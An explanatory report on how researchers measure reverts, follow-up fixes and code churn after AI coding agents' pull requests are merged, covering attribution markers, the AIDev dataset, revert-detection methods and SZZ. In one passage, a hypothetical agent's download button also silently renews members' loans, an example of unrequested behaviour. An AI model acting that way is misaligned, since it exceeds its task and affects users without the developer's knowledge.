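# Reverts and follow-up fixes after AI agents' code changes are merged

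## What can happen to an agent's change after it is merged

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model works on a programming task in a loop: it reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests and uses the results to try again until it judges the task complete. Many agents then submit the finished change to the project on their own. Agents came into common use in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by February 2026, 22% to 29% of 128,018 active projects on GitHub, the most widely used code-hosting site, had adopted them. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 72% or more among projects started after August 2025.

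After a project accepts an agent's change, other people run the code and build on it. Some changes stay as they are, while others are removed the next day, need repairs, or gradually disappear as developers rework the surrounding code. Researchers have counted all of these events, but understanding their counts requires some terms from version control, the record-keeping that lets many people edit the same code.

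### Commits, pull requests and merges

Git, the version control system GitHub uses, records changes as commits. A commit is a saved set of edits with an author's name, a date, a message and an identifier. Git computes the identifier from the commit's contents and its place in the history, so any change to the commit produces a different identifier. A commit's diff shows its edits as lines added and lines deleted. A repository contains a project's files and their whole history.

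In many projects, contributors commit their changes to a branch, a separate named line of work that starts from the main code. They then open a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that the project reviews and then merges or closes. Merging applies the changes to the main code. GitHub offers three ways to merge. An ordinary merge keeps the branch's commits as they are, a squash merge replaces them all with one new commit, and a rebase merge copies them one by one onto the end of the main code. Squashing and rebasing create commits with new identifiers, which makes it harder to trace a change from its PR into the main code.

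From here on, this report uses an invented example. A public library keeps its website's code on GitHub. A developer there asks an agent to add a button that lets members download their current loans as a spreadsheet, with the title and due date of each book. The agent makes three commits on a branch, adding 60 lines across two files, and opens a PR. On Monday the developer reads the PR and squash merges it. The main branch now has one new commit with all 60 lines, and its history does not include the agent's three original commits.

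On Tuesday a colleague may revert the change. A revert is a later commit that undoes all or part of an earlier change. Git creates this commit with the opposite diff, which deletes the 60 lines. The Monday commit remains in the history, and the revert's message usually includes the identifier of the commit it undoes.

Alternatively, the library keeps the button and repairs it on Thursday with a second PR that changes two lines to correct the due dates. This is a follow-up fix, a later change that repairs a fault introduced by a particular earlier merge. If the fault is on the live website and every member who opens the loans page gets an error, the developers will push a repair within the hour. An urgent follow-up fix to software already released or running is called a hotfix.

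The button may instead have nothing wrong with it. Three weeks later a developer rebuilds the feature so that it can print the list too, and rewrites 25 of the 60 lines. Those 25 lines count as churn, which is recently added code that someone soon changes or deletes. Churn is 42% if the researcher looks at the first month, and zero if the researcher looks at only the first two weeks. Studies use different windows and units, so a churn figure can't be interpreted without its definition. Line survival is how long an added line stays in the code without anyone changing or deleting it. After three weeks, 35 of the 60 lines are still there.

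The measures overlap, since the Tuesday revert also counts as 100% churn. Churn also gives more weight to the harmless rebuild, which touches 25 lines, than to the Thursday fix, which corrected a real fault but touches only two, about 3%. Line counts show how much code people rewrote, but very little about how much of it was bad.

### Unrequested behavior, omission and defect

Suppose the library reverted the change on Tuesday. At least three different failures could lie behind that.

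The button may work as asked but also renew every loan due within a week each time someone clicks it. The renewals are an example of unrequested behavior, which is anything a change does that the task did not ask for or require. If the agent also wrote a small function to format spreadsheet files, that would not count, even though the task never mentioned it, because the download needs that function or something like it.

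In another version of the story, the downloaded file lists the titles but not the due dates. Leaving out something the task asked for is an omission. In a third version, each due date is a day early because the code converts it to the wrong time zone. This is a defect, meaning the change does something the task asked for but does it wrongly.

A test written from the task description would catch the missing column and the wrong dates, but it would pass the button that renews loans, since nobody thinks to test for renewals on a download. Yet all three cases can appear in the repository as a revert commit that deletes 60 lines. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the change did and what the developer asked for, but Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that a repository generally holds the agent's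 final output without the prompt. The exception is a task that a developer hands over as an issue, a written report or request on the project's GitHub page, because the issue's text then serves as the prompt. Codex, OpenAI's agent, records its runs in detail and links to those records from its PRs, but only people with access on OpenAI's servers can open the links.

### How researchers attribute a change to an agent

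A Git commit has no field for "written by an AI", so researchers infer authorship from account names, commit signatures or PR metadata. An agent-attributed change is a merged change attributed to an agent on this basis. These traces are evidence that an agent wrote the change, but they don't prove it.

The easiest way to tell that an agent wrote a PR is to look at the account that opened it. Devin, Cognition's agent, uses a bot account with "Devin" in its name, and GitHub's agent Copilot also has its own account. If the account belongs to a person, the branch name may still identify the agent, because Codex, Copilot and Cursor (an agent built into a code editor) start their branch names with codex/, copilot/ and cursor/. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, ends commit messages with a "Co-authored-by" line, a convention for crediting extra authors, that names Claude. PR descriptions can also name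 the agent. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 567 Claude Code PRs for *On the Use of Agentic Coding* by searching descriptions for "Generated with Claude Code". Some PRs also carry a label with the agent's name.

If the library's agent was Codex, the PR would have come from the developer's own account, and the branch name, something like codex/loan-download, might be the only clue. That name is in the PR, but the lines are in a squashed commit in the main code. To connect the two, Robbes and colleagues in *Agentic Much?* downloaded each project's PRs from January 2025 onward and flagged those whose branch or label matched a known agent. In each flagged PR, they flagged every commit by the PR's author. They then worked out whether the project had merged, squashed or rebased the PR, to find the corresponding commits in the main code and flag those too.

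A squash merge makes this imprecise, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge, because the single new commit may be only partly an agent's work. If the library's developer had added a fourth commit to reword the button, her line would now be attributed to the agent. Such mixtures are common. Watanabe and colleagues found that 45.1% of the merged PRs in the Claude Code collection were changed between opening and merging.

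*Agentic Much?* discards revert commits as housekeeping noise. This does little harm to an estimate of adoption, but a study that reuses the procedure to examine what happens after a merge should keep those commits, because they are the events being studied.

When a marker is present, it is seldom wrong. Two of the researchers independently checked each item in samples of about 400 flagged commits and 400 flagged PRs. After they settled their disagreements, 8 of the 397 commits that still existed were false positives and another 19 were borderline, while one of 398 PRs was a false positive. The error rate was low partly because the researchers dropped unreliable markers. For instance, they dropped files called CONVENTIONS.md, which can hold instructions for the agent Aider but in most projects contain advice for human developers.

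### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on agents' PRs draws on one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It covers 932,791 PRs by five agents, from 116,211 repositories and 72,189 developers, up to 1 August 2025. For most of these PRs, it has only basic facts such as title, agent, dates and whether the project merged the PR. A subset of 33,596 PRs comes from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks, a rough gauge of popularity). For this subset, AIDev also includes review comments, linked issues, a timeline of events and the diff of each commit, which researchers need to follow a change after it is merged.

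*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) gives the search rules behind the first edition. The table lists these rules alongside each agent's PR count in the later popular subset. The counts come from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

| Agent | Trace searched for | PRs counted from | PRs in the popular subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | branch prefix codex/ | 16 May 2025 | 21,799 |
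| GitHub Copilot | branch prefix copilot/, plus Copilot's own login | 1 January 2025 | 4,970 |
| Devin | Devin's bot account | 24 December 2024 | 4,827 |
| Cursor | branch prefix cursor/ | 1 January 2025 | 1,541 |
| Claude Code | co-author line naming Claude | 24 February 2025 | 459 |

The first edition contains 456,535 PRs up to 22 June 2025, and its popular subset was much smaller, with 7,122 PRs from 856 repositories that have at least 500 stars. Both subsets are called AIDev-pop, so two studies of AIDev-pop can use quite different samples.

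AIDev also includes a baseline of human-written PRs for comparison with the agents' PRs. For the first edition, Li and colleagues sampled 6,628 PRs created in 2025 in the same popular repositories, leaving out those they had attributed to agents. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), the agents' PRs in the popular subset run from December 2024 to July 2025, while the human PRs run from January to June 2025.

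These agents are old by October 2026, but researchers still use data on them. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) sampled its PRs from AIDev that month. The mix of agents is also out of date. Codex accounts for 65% of AIDev's popular subset and Claude Code for a little over 1%, whereas Claude Code was by far the most common agent in the newer projects that Robbes and colleagues surveyed in April 2026. Part of this difference comes from how the data was collected. Codex submits its work as PRs, but in 2025 Claude Code mostly left traces in commits, so a dataset of PRs misses much of what it wrote.

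### Where attribution fails

Codex is the largest group in AIDev and the hardest to trace at the level of individual commits. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent PRs from AIDev, 2,834 of them by Codex, and tried to establish who wrote each commit. Codex's commits carry the developer's own GitHub login, and fewer than 2% have any marker. The branch name can show that Codex opened a PR but not which of its commits Codex wrote, so the researchers left Codex out of the commit analysis. For the other four agents, marked commits made up 78.8% of the average merged PR. The researchers treat this as a minimum, because their method counts unmarked agent commits as human.

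Makers of agents have since improved the markers, unevenly. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) dates a co-author line for Codex to early 2026, but OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* shows that the line depends on a feature setting and that a developer can blank it out. GitHub has gone further. According to its *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Copilot is the author of each of its commits, the person who assigned the task is the co-author, and the message links to the session log. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that Copilot has also signed its commits since April 2026, so anyone can verify that the agent made a commit and that nobody altered it afterwards. Claude Code usually lists the person as the author and the agent as the co-author, so a script that reads only the author field will attribute Copilot's work to Copilot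 but Claude Code's work to a human. None of these 2026 markers help with AIDev's PRs, which are older.

Developers can also remove the traces an agent leaves. Claude Code has a setting that turns off its co-author line, and Robbes and colleagues found guidance files (standing instructions that an agent reads before it starts) with a rule against signing commits. More than 40% of the projects where they found some sign of an agent had no marker on any commit. Some of those projects may have set up an agent and hardly used it, but others presumably contain unmarked agent work.

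Commit size gives a hint of how much agent work is unmarked. The median commit without an agent's marker adds 10 lines in older projects and 29 in projects created after August 2025. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly write so much more per commit, and suspect that many of these "human" commits are unmarked agent work. They call this a hypothesis that needs validation. Another possible explanation is that projects a few months old grow in larger commits than mature ones.

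Hidden agent work of this kind is counted in the human baseline, which shrinks the measured difference between agents and humans. Suppose agents' changes need a follow-up fix at rate $a$ and human changes at rate $h$, and a share $u$ of the supposedly human changes is unmarked agent work with the same rate $a$. The baseline's measured rate is then $(1-u)h + ua$, and the measured difference is $(1-u)(a-h)$ instead of $a-h$. With invented figures of 6% for agents, 3% for humans and 20% hidden agent work, the baseline's measured rate is 3.6%. The difference shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.4, and the ratio from 2 to about 1.7. If agents do better than humans on some measure, that advantage shrinks in the same proportion. If human work filed under an agent's name also makes up a share $v$ of the agent group, the measured difference shrinks further, to $(1-u-v)(a-h)$.

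So, on these assumptions, a measured difference is an underestimate. The weakest assumption is that unmarked agent changes resemble marked ones. Developers who switch the markers off might supervise their agents more closely. If their unmarked changes needed fewer fixes than human ones, they would widen the measured gap between agents and the baseline.

Searching a baseline of human PRs for agent markers cannot rule out unmarked agent code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ran their commit classifier on the human PRs too and found that marked agent commits made up 0.9% of the average PR, which confirms only that few openly marked commits had slipped in. The risk of unmarked ones depends partly on the choice of baseline. Watanabe and colleagues paired each Claude Code PR with a human PR by the same author in the same repository, which removes differences in skill between people. But someone who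 uses Claude Code openly for one PR may well use it without a marker for the next. To find enough matches, they had to include human PRs from as far back as April 2024, before Claude Code existed. Those older PRs are less likely to contain unmarked agent code, but using them means comparing work from different periods.

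## Tracing a revert to the merge it undoes

To count how many merges attributed to agents were later reverted, researchers must link each revert to the merge it undoes. Git records that link only in the text of the revert's message. Researchers use four clues: the commit identifier in the message, the PR number that GitHub adds, words such as "revert", and the diff. Each clue identifies a different set of reverts, and the choice can change the measured revert rate more than tenfold.

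### The commit identifier in the message

If the colleague undoes Monday's commit with `git revert`, Git titles the new commit "Revert" followed by the original title, and its message includes "This reverts commit" followed by the original commit's full 40-character identifier. Adam Johnson's guide to finding reverted commits, *Git* (2024), recommends searching the project's history for "reverts commit" followed by that identifier. False matches are rare because the identifier is unlikely to appear by accident, and the search works on very large histories. *ReDef* (2025), which used reverts to find faulty changes, counted about 430,000 of them in 22 projects.

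However, the search needs the right commit's identifier. The revert's message contains the squashed commit's identifier, so a researcher who searches for the agent's three original commits listed in the PR will find nothing and wrongly conclude that the library kept the change. A rebase merge causes the same problem. It also leaves three separate commits in the main code, so the colleague may revert only one of them and undo only part of the PR.

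Developers can also change or replace the message. According to Git's manual, Git opens the message in an editor before saving the revert, so the developer can delete the line with the identifier. Another option undoes the changes in the developer's files but lets her commit them with her own message, which is useful for undoing several commits at once. A third option, which Git's developers added to encourage people to explain their reverts, shortens the identifier and lets the developer give the reason in the title. Searching for the full identifier or for "Revert" in titles will miss such a revert.

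### The PR number from GitHub's revert button

GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* explains that the Revert button on a merged PR opens a new PR that reverts the original merge commit. Someone then has to merge that PR too. GitHub names the new branch after the old PR's number and branch, so if the library's PR was number 212, the revert's branch is called revert-212-codex/loan-download. Squash merging doesn't break this link, because the PR's number doesn't depend on its commits. A script that looks for codex/ anywhere in a branch name, and not just at the start, will wrongly count the revert as another PR by Codex.

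Using the button requires write permission, and a developer may have to revert the commits by hand if the revert conflicts with later changes or if someone merged the PR outside GitHub. Conflicts become more likely as others build on the code, so a count of button reverts probably overrepresents changes that projects undid quickly. The count may also include revert PRs that nobody merged, unless the researcher checks for them.

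The compiler project LLVM searches its own history for both clues with a script called *revert checker*. A comment in the script estimates that identifiers and PR numbers together catch about 80% of reverts, and a person has to trace the rest. One message in the developers' sample gave a full identifier for one commit and a shortened one for a second, which the script could not reliably interpret. Projects that include these clues less consistently than LLVM may well catch less than 80%.

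### Keywords in titles and messages

A search for the word "revert" finds reverts whose messages contain neither an identifier nor a PR number. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) includes a commit message that begins "Reverted the part of the previous commit". The developer had changed how a class worked, found that too many filters depended on the old way, and undid only that part. A person reading the history can tell which commit this was, but a script has to rely on a guess, perhaps the last change to the same file.

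Keyword searches also match commits that undo nothing, such as "Fix crash when a member reverts a draft", and miss reverts that don't use the keyword, such as "Back out loan download" and "Restore old loans page". Adding synonyms to the search finds more reverts, but also more commits that only mention restoring something.

### Comparing diffs

The last method compares diffs and ignores commit messages. It checks whether a later commit reverses the merged change by deleting every line it added and restoring every line it deleted. *Characterizing and Identifying Reverted Commits*, a study of 125,241 commits in ten open source projects from before coding agents, combined this comparison with a search of the messages. Comparing diffs can find a revert that the commit message doesn't mention, such as when a colleague deletes the library's button in a commit titled "Simplify loans page".

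Requiring an exact inverse misses partial reverts, though, such as when the colleague keeps the function that formats dates and deletes the other 40 of the 60 lines. The researcher can instead set a cutoff for the share of merged lines that the later commit must delete to count as a revert. The colleague deleted 67% and the harmless rebuild in section 1 deleted 42%, so a cutoff of 40% would count the rebuild as a revert, while one of 70% would miss the colleague's partial revert. Even the exact test gives false matches for very small changes. For example, a developer might turn a setting on for a weekend and off again on Monday, though nothing went wrong.

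No method reliably catches a silent rewrite, in which a developer replaces the agent's code with a different solution and doesn't mention the old code in the commit message. A silent rewrite discards the agent's work as completely as a revert does, but its diff is not the inverse of the agent's diff.

### Reverts before a merge, and changes that come back

Some reverts happen inside a PR before the project merges it. For example, an agent's second commit fails the tests, and its third commit reverts the second. A squash merge leaves both commits out of the main branch's history. An ordinary or rebase merge keeps them, so a keyword search finds a revert that never undid anything the project had accepted. The 2.66% in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, a study on the programme of the 2026 Mining Software Repositories conference, is the share of PRs that contain a reverting commit, not the share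 of merged PRs that a project later undoes.

Other changes are restored after a revert. When a developer reverts an ordinary merge, Git still counts the branch's commits as merged, so merging the same branch again does not restore them. To get the change back, she reverts the revert. Git titles this commit "Reapply", but the body of its message still begins "This reverts commit", so a keyword search of whole messages counts it as a second revert. A search by commit identifier links it to the first revert, not to the original change.

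A researcher can follow the chain of reverts to tell whether a change is still in the code. After an odd number of reverts it is out, and after an even number it is back in. The researcher must still choose whether to count every change that was ever reverted or only those that stayed out. If the library reverts the button on Tuesday and reapplies it on Wednesday, the change was reverted once but is in use at the end of the month. If the developer instead opens a new PR with the button and a correction, there is no chain to follow, so the original PR counts as permanently reverted even though most of its lines are back.

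### Kraishan's 90-day revert rates

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) gives revert rates for all five agents in AIDev's popular subset, based on 26,283 merged PRs by agents and people, each followed for 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for PRs by people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. Like all results from AIDev, these concern agents from mid-2025 or earlier.

Kraishan compares the groups by odds ratio. The odds of a revert (the share reverted divided by the share not reverted) are 0.130 for people and 0.065 for Codex, so Codex's odds ratio is 0.50. Devin's is 1.31. The differences between people and Copilot (12.5% reverted), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) could be due to chance. For Claude Code this is weak evidence of similarity, because with only 267 PRs the data are consistent with odds ratios from 0.60 to 1.36.

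Kraishan describes these as the rates at which projects reverted the PRs, but his method, as described, can also count reverts of other changes to the same file. For each merged PR, he took the file with the most changes, retrieved from GitHub all commits that touched it in the next 90 days, and flagged those with revert-style messages. He describes no step that checks whether a flagged commit undid the PR. If the library merges a PR that changes the loans page in March, and a developer reverts her own unrelated change to the same page in April, the March PR appears to count as reverted.

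Even infrequent unrelated reverts can produce rates like these. If revert-style commits touch a file at random, $\lambda$ times per 90 days on average, the chance of at least one in the window is $1-e^{-\lambda}$. For that chance to be 11.5%, $\lambda$ must be about 0.12, or one such commit to the file every two years. The human rate could therefore be 11.5% even if no PR in the sample had been undone. The count also misses reverts that leave the PR's most-changed file alone and, as Kraishan acknowledges, silent rewrites.

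The human baseline is also less closely matched than it looks. Kraishan took human PRs only from the 810 repositories that also had agent PRs, and capped the number from each. Those repositories contain 9,750 agent PRs, merged or not, but the revert comparison uses 23,248 merged agent PRs. At least 58% of the agent PRs compared therefore come from repositories with no human PRs in the sample. If the projects where people used Codex revert less in general, or rarely use the word "revert" in their messages, Codex will look better than it is. The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow, because one revert-style commit can flag every PR that changed the same file in the previous 90 days.

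The files that Codex's PRs changed most received slightly more follow-up commits than those in the human sample, so they had at least as many chances to pick up a stray revert. Codex's low rate therefore does not seem to come from files with little later activity.

### Greptile's revert rates

*Rise of the Overnight Agents* (Gupta, 2026) uses a much stricter test, GitHub's revert branch names. Gupta co-founded Greptile, which sells AI code review, and his data are PRs that its customers merged between 15 March and 14 April 2026. Greptile has a commercial interest in how people see agents' code, and nobody outside the company can check the data. Its product had also reviewed every PR, so some faults that would have led to a revert were presumably fixed before the merge.

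The table sets his rates beside Kraishan's, both per 1,000 merged PRs.

| Author | Kraishan, 2025 PRs | Gupta, spring 2026 PRs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 61 | 1.19 | 51 |
| Claude Code | 105 | 1.80 | 58 |
| People | 115 | 2.72 | 42 |
| Cursor | 114 | 3.41 | 33 |
| Devin | 145 | 3.50 | 41 |

Gupta's figures for Cursor and Devin are based on few reverts. Multiplying the revert rates by the number of merged PRs gives about 25 reverts for Cursor and 39 for Devin, compared with 20 and 30 at the human rate. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, but the larger ones for Codex (31 reverts, compared with 71 at the human rate) and Claude Code (358, compared with 541) are unlikely to be.

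Gupta also compared PRs of similar size by developers who had opened at least three PRs with an agent and three without. For changes to a single file, the revert rate was 3.36 per 1,000 with an agent and 2.99 without. The rates were level for changes to two or three files. Agents' larger PRs were reverted less often than people's, although Gupta had expected the opposite. For changes to more than ten files, the rates were 2.57 with an agent and 3.57 without.

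The absolute rates are almost certainly too low. They leave out reverts that developers made by hand, and Gupta does not give a follow-up period for each PR. If he counted only reverts made within the same month, a PR merged on 14 April had hardly any time to be reverted.

### The same 1,000 merges under each definition

A hypothetical project shows how two sound counts of the same history can differ so much. It merges 1,000 PRs in 90 days. Developers undo three of them with GitHub's button and five with git revert, which leaves the original commit's identifier in the message. They undo part of another four by hand, with messages like "revert the cache change", and rewrite two more without mentioning it. That makes 14 changes undone in whole or in part. The project also has six revert-style commits that concern none of the 1,000 PRs, because they undo older changes, reapply changes or clean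 up inside a branch.

Suppose each of the 18 revert-style commits touches a file that was the most-changed file in six recently merged PRs. This is plausible because reverts tend to happen in files that people change often.

| What the researcher counts | Count per 1,000 merges |
|---|---|
| Revert branches from GitHub's button, as Gupta does | 3 |
| Those plus identifiers in messages | 8 |
| Changes undone in whole or in part | 14 |
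| All revert-style commits | 18 |
| PRs whose main file a revert-style commit touched, as Kraishan does | up to 108 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 36, close to the gap between Gupta and Kraishan. They differ because button reverts are only some of the reverts, and because one revert can flag several PRs. I chose the numbers to fit, so they show only that the definitions could account for the whole gap. Popular public projects may also revert more often than paying customers of a review company. *Why are Commits being Reverted?* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016), which predates the agents, found that six open source and industrial projects reverted 1% to 5% of their commits, or 10 to 50 per 1,000, which is between the Gupta and Kraishan rates.

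Despite the gap, Codex is lowest and Devin highest in both counts, with Claude Code a little below people. The counts cover different projects and years and use different tests, so this ordering is unlikely to be an artifact of either test. It could still come from the kind of work people give each agent.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoids matching reverts to merges. It studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged PRs per engineer with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly PRs per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90% of its PRs as AI-authored.

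He and colleagues measured reverts as a share of all PRs, identifying them by title, commit prefix and branch name. The share fell slightly over the period. Among developers who adopted AI tools, revert PRs grew 1.4-fold while all PRs grew 1.8-fold. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on tracing individual PRs. If the company had reverted AI-authored PRs twice as often as others, the share should have nearly doubled by the time nine in ten PRs were AI-authored.

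The revert share can fall while the number of reverts rises, though. If a company goes from 1,000 PRs with 10 reverts to 1,800 PRs with 14, its revert share falls from 1% to 0.8%, but it has 40% more reverts to deal with. Reverts also depend on someone noticing a fault, and people were looking less closely. The share of PRs with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

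Teams may also now fix faulty changes they would once have reverted, since fixes take less effort with an agent. Bug-fix PRs per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than PRs overall. He and colleagues cannot tell whether those fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They did find that in the week after an AI-authored PR was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. This points more to developers being busier than to extra repairs.

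In their data, AI-authored PRs were 5.9 percentage points less likely to be reverts than other PRs by the same author in the same month. This measures how often AI-authored PRs undo earlier changes, not how often the company undid AI-authored PRs. Developers presumably press the revert button themselves, and the resulting PR gets no AI label. The gap suggests that roughly 6% or more of the unlabeled PRs were reverts, since a share can't fall below zero, though the statistical model makes this only a rough inference. That is far above the rates at Greptile's customers, which is more evidence that counting button reverts misses many reverts.

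### Task mix

Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and tasks differ in how often they end in a revert. This confounds every comparison between agents and people, and between one agent and another. A group's overall revert rate is

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of its work that is of type $k$ and $r_k$ is the revert rate for that type. Suppose projects revert 1% of routine changes and 10% of risky ones, no matter who wrote them. If 80% of an agent's work is routine, its rate is 2.8%. If only half of people's work is routine, theirs is 5.5%. The agent appears to do twice as well, much as Codex does in Kraishan's data, though by construction it is no better at either kind of task.

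Real differences between kinds of work can be larger than that. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018), a study of the Linux kernel, found that developers later reverted 2.81% of the patches people made by hand, but only about 0.3% of those made with tools that find or repair standard faults. The tools were not language models and handled narrow, well-understood problems, which probably explains much of the ninefold gap.

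Gupta suspected that developers gave agents the easy work, and tested this by comparing PR sizes. The same developers' PRs had a median of 171 lines with an agent and 143 without, which he took as evidence against this. But size is a poor measure of difficulty. An agent may write more lines for the same job, and a two-line change to payment code can be riskier than 400 lines of tests. Gupta concedes that a developer's decision to write a change by hand may reflect how risky it is.

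Only merged PRs can be reverted, so the decision to merge adds another layer of selection. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects merged 82.6% of Codex's PRs in AIDev's popular subset, 53.8% of Devin's and 43.0% of Copilot's. Codex has the highest merge rate and also the lowest revert rate. If screening by reviewers explained the differences in reverts, the agents with the lowest merge rates should have the fewest. People may have given Codex safer tasks, or Codex may have written better code.

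Merge rates are a rough measure of screening. In a sample of 600 rejected agent PRs, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) attributes only 22% of the rejections to problems in the code, and many of the others to reviewers who abandoned the PR. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 manually inspected PRs, concludes that merge outcomes reflect a project's workflow as well as an agent's ability. Reverts have a similar problem, because a project may revert a change during a redesign even if nothing was wrong with it. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main outcome for this reason.

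Comparing agents and people within one repository and one type of task would remove part of the confounding. AIDev includes a table of task types that could help, but a label like "bug fix" covers both a typo and a fault that loses data. Randomly assigning each issue in a project's queue to an agent or a developer would do better. Kraishan, Gupta, and He and colleagues all had to work with PRs whose authors had chosen for themselves whether to use an agent.

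## Linking follow-up fixes and hotfixes to the merge they repair

Git writes the identifier of the undone commit into a revert's message, but it adds no such link to a fix. When the library's developer corrects the due dates on Thursday, her commit message may be only "Fix due dates", and a researcher has to trace the fault to Monday's merge. The researcher can trace the lines changed by the fix back to the commit that wrote them, or start from the merge and look for later fixes to the same files. Studies of agents' PRs have used both approaches and reached conflicting results on whether agents' changes need more repairs than people's.

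### Tracing a fix back with SZZ

The standard algorithm for tracing a fix back to the change it repairs is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, describes how the original version did the first and last of its four steps.

1. Find the commits that fix bugs. The original version matched commits to reports in the project's bug tracker. Many later studies search commit messages for words such as "fix" or "bug" instead.
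2. List the lines that each fix deleted or modified.
3. Run `git blame` on the code as it was just before the fix. For each line, this command shows the commit that last changed it.
4. Discard any commit made after someone reported the bug, unless there is evidence that it was a partial fix or caused some other bug.

The commits that remain are the suspected causes. In the library's case, `git blame` shows that Monday's squashed commit last changed both of the lines that the Thursday fix changed. That commit belongs to PR 212, whose branch name, codex/loan-download, attributes it to Codex. Squashing helps here because all 60 lines lead to one commit and so to one PR, though it makes reverts harder to trace.

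PRs can also help with the first step, matching bug reports to fixes. *PR-SZZ* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) used them this way in six open source projects. On average, the PRs matched a further 18% of all bug reports to a fix, and the share of commits picked as causes that were correct rose by 16 percentage points.

### Where SZZ goes wrong

`git blame` shows who last changed a line, who may not be the person who broke it. If a colleague re-indents the library's export file on Wednesday, SZZ will attribute the wrong due dates to her commit. Researchers have written many variants of SZZ to deal with this. AG-SZZ ignores cosmetic changes such as whitespace, and RA-SZZ ignores refactorings, which restructure code without changing what it does. When several candidate commits remain, R-SZZ picks the most recent and L-SZZ picks the one that changed the most lines.

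Basic SZZ also has nothing to trace when a fix only adds lines. If the download crashes for members with no loans, the developer adds a check and deletes nothing. Developers usually repair omissions by adding what was missing, so a study that relies on basic SZZ will tend to undercount them.

Sometimes the cause of a bug is in different code from the fix. For example, a developer may rename a function and forget to update the code that calls it. The fix changes the calling code, whose history doesn't include the rename. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the cause and the fix had no file in common in more than 13% of the Linux kernel cases examined. The choice of diff algorithm can also affect the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites work in which changing it altered SZZ's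 output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes.

To measure SZZ's accuracy, researchers need bugs whose cause they already know. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, collected fixes in which the developer had named the commit at fault. Kondo and colleagues took 79 of these, all in Java, removed clues to the cause from the commit messages, and asked Claude Code to find the cause in each repository without telling it how to search. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of true causes it found, was 0.771, compared with 0.696 for the best of ten existing methods. After the researchers corrected mislabeled cases and ambiguous definitions in the test set, Claude Code scored 0.938.

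In about 80% of runs, Claude Code read the commit history before any individual diff, so it could find causes that share no lines with the fix. Some recent tools also use language models, but start from `git blame`. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets the model search more widely if blame fails. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) follows blame with a binary search of the history, in which the model checks at each step whether the bug was already there. All these tests probably overstate how well the methods work, since they rely on causes that developers named, which are usually easy to identify.

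### SZZ applied to agents' merges

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used SZZ to compare 2,275 merged agent PRs with 2,275 merged human PRs from popular Python repositories. They divided the time between each repository's first and last agent PR into four equal periods and drew equal numbers of agent and human PRs from each. In every period, a smaller share of agent PRs than human PRs contained a commit that SZZ identified as introducing a bug. The difference was significant only in the last period (p = 0.021), and would not be after correcting for four comparisons. The effect sizes were negligible in all four periods.

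This is evidence against a large gap in either direction, but the method could easily hide a moderate one. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified fixes by keywords that include "fail" and "resolve", which also occur in messages like "Resolve merge conflict". For each false fix, SZZ traces lines that nobody repaired. If this happens equally often to agents' and people's code, it narrows the measured gap between the two rates. The share of agents' PRs blamed for a bug also fell between the second and third parts. The researchers suggest that developers got better at checking agents' work or that the agents improved. But they describe no fixed follow-up period, so there may have been less time to find faults in later PRs.

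*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) applies a cruder test to more than 60 million bug fixes. For each fix by a person, it checks whether an agent made the previous commit to the same file. It then divides the share of fixes that follow an agent's commit by the agent's share of all the project's commits. A ratio of 1 would be expected by chance. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for the open source agent OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. So if Claude Code made 10% of a project's commits, it made the previous commit to the same file for only about 3% of people's bug fixes.

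These ratios are weak evidence of how often agents introduce bugs. They would be low if agents and people mostly worked on different files, and they count only fixes made by people. If developers usually have agents repair their own work, the ratios leave out most of the relevant fixes.

### Looking forward from the merge

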